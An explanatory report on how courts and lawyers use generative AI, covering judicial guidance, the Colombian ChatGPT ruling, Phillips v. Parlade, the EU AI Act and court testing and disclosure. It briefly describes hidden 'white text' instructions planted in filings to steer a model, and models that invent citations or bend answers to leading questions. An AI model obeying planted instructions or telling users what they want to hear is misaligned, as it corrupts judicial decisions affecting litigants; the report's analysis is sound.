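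Two federal judges to whom Grassley had written acknowledged in 2025 that their staff's use of AI had led to errors. Both had withdrawn the opinions, which contained invented citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025).

Individual courts set the detailed rules. MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes 94 federal districts each working alone, and quotes the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez: "There are no standards right now." *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) reports a survey in which one judge in three allowed AI in chambers and one in four had no official policy. The local courts of Washington, D.C. have a firmer rule, quoted in D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*, that users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool". InternetUA's *Судова система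 США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who chairs the federal task force, said in September 2026 that it had prepared 30 recommendations and might present more within a year.

Some judges set their own limits on using AI. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 US judges in late 2025. Several treated AI like an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Under that rule, a judge who is undecided about a case should not ask a model to predict the outcome.

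In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its latest *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* in October 2025, replacing a version from six months earlier. Judges remain personally responsible for everything produced in their name. *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, describes summarising long texts and administrative work as acceptable uses, but not legal research or analysis. The guidance also covers "white text", which is text that a person hides in a document so that software reads it and people do not. A party could use it to plant an instruction such as "find for the claimant" in a witness statement.

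### ChatGPT's answers in a Colombian judgment

Colombia's Constitutional Court has examined what a judge may do with a GPT model. The case began when a mother asked for her autistic son to be exempt from health insurance fees and for the insurer to pay for his transport to therapy. She won in December 2022, and the insurer appealed. The appeal judge upheld the ruling in January 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health and copied the questions and answers into the reasons for the ruling, according to a court bulletin reproduced by Mi Manizales del Alma (2024). ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether an autistic child is exempt from paying fees for therapy.

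In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Corte Constitucional (2024) found that a judge's use of ChatGPT had not breached due process. The judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the model, so it had not replaced the judge. The Court still required judges who use such tools to disclose it, verify the answers and protect personal data. It ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the judiciary, to send the ruling to every court in the country.

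The test depends on whether the judge decided before asking ChatGPT. A written judgment can't prove this, because a judge who asked first could have written the same text. Even a judge who decided first may be too reassured by the answer, because models tend to agree with users who ask leading questions.

### The Nevada judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a US court considered whether a litigant can sue a judge for leaving a decision entirely to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, was a party to family proceedings before the Nevada state judge Mari Parlade. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade denied five of Phillips's motions together because they lacked a required heading, "memorandum of points and authorities". Phillips replied that the heading was there, though not in capital letters, and took the mistake as proof that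 AI had read the motions and nobody had checked.

That inference is weak. A simple search for the capitalised phrase would make this mistake, and a hurried clerk might too, but a GPT model would normally recognise the heading in lower case.

Phillips alleged that Parlade had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" and that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act. US judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, even malicious or mistaken ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim on 12 August 2026, holding that issuing a ruling "is clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*). Immunity therefore applied, and Phillips cannot bring the claim again.

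Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may leave a ruling to AI. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Phillips was also a poor candidate to bring a test case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge counted at least ten federal cases that Phillips had based on alleged misconduct linked to state courts, none of which succeeded.

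Judicial immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how the judge produced it. A litigant who suspects that a model decided the case must therefore appeal or file a complaint about the judge's conduct. An appeal can correct an error of law or fact, but the litigant may never learn that a model was involved.

### Lawyers

A lawyer's duty of competence covers the tools they use. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), lawyers should understand the limits of generative AI and check its output as far as the tool and the task require. Judicial guidance for England and Wales, quoted by Doughty Street Chambers, says all legal representatives "are responsible for the material they put before the court/tribunal". Many US judges have issued standing orders about AI in filings. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many of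 these orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, so a lawyer may not know whether they cover an ordinary search engine.

Courts can punish lawyers for carelessness without finding that they meant to deceive. In August 2026, a federal judge in Arizona formally reprimanded a lawyer for AI-generated errors in four filings, including an opposition to a request for $496,879.44 in legal fees. The judge found the lawyer negligent even if the mistakes were unintentional, according to Mealey's *Arizona Attorney Hit With Formal Reprimand For AI Errors* (2026). But a Michigan federal court declined to sanction a government lawyer who had cited a non-existent immigration case, *Taylor v. Hott*. The judge thought AI had probably invented the case, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

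These rules work for citations, which a lawyer can look up in minutes, but they help little with a forecast. The customer's lawyer in the earlier settlement example could verify every case the product cited and still not know whether its 70% forecast was right. American conduct rules also require a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgment when advising a client. In practice, the lawyer should form a view of the case before seeing the forecast and tell the client how much of the advice depends on the product.

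### Developers and the EU AI Act

Users have had little success in making developers pay for errors in legal work. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a lawsuit that followed a lawyer's referral for discipline over a brief with AI-generated errors. The court officials had immunity, and the judge declined jurisdiction over the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI, so the ruling leaves open whether OpenAI could be liable.

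The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties in advance. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to help judicial authorities, or people acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. The list also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the result has legal effects for the parties.

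| Use | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| A court's system proposes an outcome from the case file | High-risk |
| An arbitrator's system proposes a binding award | High-risk |
| A law firm forecasts its own client's chances | Outside this category |
| Court software removes names from judgments or schedules hearings | Outside this category |
| The police score a person's risk of committing a crime from a personality profile alone | Banned |

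The law firm's tool falls outside the category because a judicial authority does not use it. The same forecasting software enters the category if a vendor sells it to a court for deciding cases, although the model and its errors are identical. A litigant can therefore lose a good claim because either side's lawyer relied on an unregulated forecast.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their data, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Oversight includes staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For a large company, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

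Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use that its maker did not intend can take on the maker's duties. This means OpenAI is not automatically the responsible developer when a judge uses ChatGPT, and a court that builds a decision aid on a GPT model could have to document and test it. OpenAI would still have the lighter duties of a general-purpose model provider, such as giving technical information to companies that build on its models.

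The Act does not say that an accuracy figure must come from forecasts, so a developer could try to declare 85% accuracy measured on finished judgments. A regulator could object because test data must suit the system's intended purpose, but would first have to notice when the test documents were written.

The separate ban in the table's last row has applied since February 2025. It covers predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car as examples of such traits. Forecasting whether a court will convict someone already on trial is a different task, because it concerns the court's decision about an alleged past act. The ban also does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

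### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids evaluating or comparing named judges and court clerks, or predicting what they will do, so Zambrano had to disguise judges' names. A company may still forecast a French appeal from its facts or publish a court's average award, but it may not sell a lawyer the odds of winning before a named judge.

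The Constitutional Council upheld the rule in 2019, accepting the legislature's concern that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or to litigants choosing courts strategically. But the rule makes it harder to find out whether similar cases are treated alike. A parent whose chances of custody depend on which judge hears the case has an interest in that information, and so does the public. A strict reader of the law could object even to Zambrano's disguised names, because each random word still stands for one identifiable judge.

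### Systems in use in Shenzhen and planned in South Korea

Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen have used a language model in daily work since 28 June 2024. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) reported in June that the model had assisted in more than 600,000 cases. Eleven judges worked full-time with an AI company to develop it, and the company fine-tuned a Chinese model on laws, judgments and legal scholarship. The first version was about the size of GPT-3.5. China's Supreme People's Court has since built the system into a national platform, which 23 courts were testing before a wider launch.

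The system summarises the facts and the points in dispute, and suggests questions for the hearing. Its main function is to draft reasons after the judge has made a preliminary decision, and the judge then revises the draft. This is the reverse of judgment prediction, because the model is given the outcome. Under Chinese rules, AI may not replace a judge's decision however good it becomes, and judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life.

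Zhuang Liu, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty judges and developers, considers the system low-risk and useful. But Liu worries about an "echo of bias". The model always supplies well-organised arguments for the judge's first view, so judges may lose the chance to discover, while writing, that the view does not hold up. Liu stresses that this is still a hypothesis.

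Courts could run a simple test of whether a convincing draft judgment from a GPT model is evidence that the decision is right. The model would draft reasons for both possible outcomes in a sample of cases, and judges who had not worked on those cases would rate how convincing the drafts are. If the judges find both sets equally convincing, a convincing draft is no evidence that the decision is right.

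South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025. Its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on judgment prediction in *Governing Adjudication with AI* and found no study with authors from both law and engineering, and no legal work that had evaluated a Korean model.

Choi and Oh argue that constitutional principles should limit the design of prediction models from the start. These include the principles that punishment must match the offender's guilt and that judges must give reasons and remain independent. Before any deployment, they want controlled access to data and simple, interpretable models that can show how much each factor, such as a repaid debt or an earlier conviction, moved a prediction. They would also split the prediction into guilt, applicable provision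 and sentence, because Korean criminal procedure treats these as distinct questions.

The last proposal is useful beyond Korea because a single score can hide weak results on one of the three questions. The roadmap's two tasks also need different tests. A court can compare a predicted sentence with the judge's sentence soon afterwards, but a forecast of reoffending takes years to check and cannot be checked for someone who stays in prison.

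### What the responsible person would need to see

Under all these rules, a person must review the output and take responsibility for it. Whether the review catches errors depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose a court's model gets 30 of 100 appeal forecasts wrong. Six of those forecasts cite a case that does not exist, and the other 24 give well-argued reasons based on real law. A judge who checks every citation will catch those six but have no particular reason to doubt the other 24.

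| Fault | What the judge sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked | A forecast that agrees with the judge's own first impression | A list of every document in the input, with author and date, and a second run without internal notes |
| Memorised | Reasons that refer only to the documents | The model's version and training cut-off, and a run with a decisive fact changed |
| Persuaded | Reasons that seem to weigh both sides | The full conversation, the text the software extracted from each file, and runs with the parties' order swapped |

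A pending case has no judgment to leak into the model's input, but the court's file may contain a clerk's memo recommending a result. If the input includes the memo and the prediction matches it, the judge may count the clerk's opinion twice. Leakage can also affect which product a court chooses, because text that reveals the outcome can inflate a product's score on finished judgments. Careful use in individual cases will not correct a choice based on such a score.

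When a case returns for a second trial, the model's training data may include the first verdict and news coverage of the case. The model can then repeat the old result from memory and support it with passages from the new file. A judge who reads only the model's reasons would find nothing wrong with them.

Persuasion leaves more evidence, but most of it is outside the model's answer. A judge who receives a forecast from a clerk does not know that the clerk asked "are you sure?" twice before the model changed its answer. Testing whether the order of the parties' arguments affects the forecast requires extra runs, which a busy judge won't do by hand. Software could do them automatically and show how often the forecast changed.

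All of this shows only that a forecast is unstable or contaminated. A stable forecast can still be wrong, so the judge also needs the model's record on comparable cases, which a single user cannot produce.

### Testing by the courts themselves

Courts have material that researchers lack, including the parties' submissions from before the decision. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call for a secure, judiciary-controlled test environment where judges could try the leading models. Rodriguez says in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* that courts have been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI products. New Jersey's state courts have gone further than most by building their own system and training judges to use it.

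Such an environment could also run a proper forecasting test. Staff would give a model the submissions in cases that began after its release, then record its forecasts and keep them sealed until the judgments came out. Judges must not see the forecasts, because a judge who followed one would make it correct. The court would then publish accuracy, calibration and the majority baseline for each type of case.

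One objection to courts testing GPT models on their own cases is confidentiality, since OpenAI's strongest models run only on commercial servers. The results would also become outdated when OpenAI replaces the model. A small court might need years to collect enough cases, and by then the version it tested could be gone. Pooling cases between courts would help but would hide local differences.

Testing a model against past or future judgments measures how well it copies judges, including any unfairness in their decisions. That suits a tool that forecasts outcomes for litigants, but not one that advises judges. To test an advisory tool, courts would need panels of experienced lawyers to assess the same files without knowing the result, which costs far more. The test would also produce figures on individual judges, which French lawmakers have banned private companies from compiling.

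### Telling the parties

Phillips had to infer the use of AI from capital letters. With disclosure, litigants would not have to guess and could challenge the input, for instance if the software had dropped an exhibit. The case for disclosure is stronger for judges than for lawyers, because opponents can check a lawyer's filings. In ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel says that a court can reject a document when a lawyer makes a mistake, but when a judge makes one, "it becomes the law".

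Rules on whether judges must disclose their use of AI differ widely. Colombia's Constitutional Court expects judges to be open about it, while US federal judges need only consider disclosing it. Under the first English guidance, from December 2023, judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. From December 2027, EU courts that use a high-risk AI system to help make a decision about a person will have to tell that person. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision has a significant adverse effect on them, but companies cannot.

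Many judges object to disclosing their use of AI because they do not disclose conversations with their clerks, and because private deliberation protects their independence. The comparison with clerks holds for a grammar check, but not for a predicted result from a commercial product that neither party has been able to examine. Disclosure may also encourage appeals and weaken public trust, though secrecy protects that trust only until someone finds out. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a US appeals court warned against letting the public think that federal judges outsource their judgment.

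Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that US efforts to write AI rules have run into practical concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI, and that officials are close to shelving the project. At a 2026 conference held by the legal software company Everlaw, three judges discussed where disclosure rules fall short (Pemberton, 2026, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*).

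A narrower disclosure duty would avoid many of the problems of definition. A court would have to notify the parties only when a model had proposed or predicted an outcome in their case and the judge had seen that output before deciding. Spell-checking, search and transcription would need no notice. The notice would name the model and its version and list the documents it received, and the parties could comment before the judgment. The rule would still depend on judges reporting their own use, including anything they typed into a chatbot at home.
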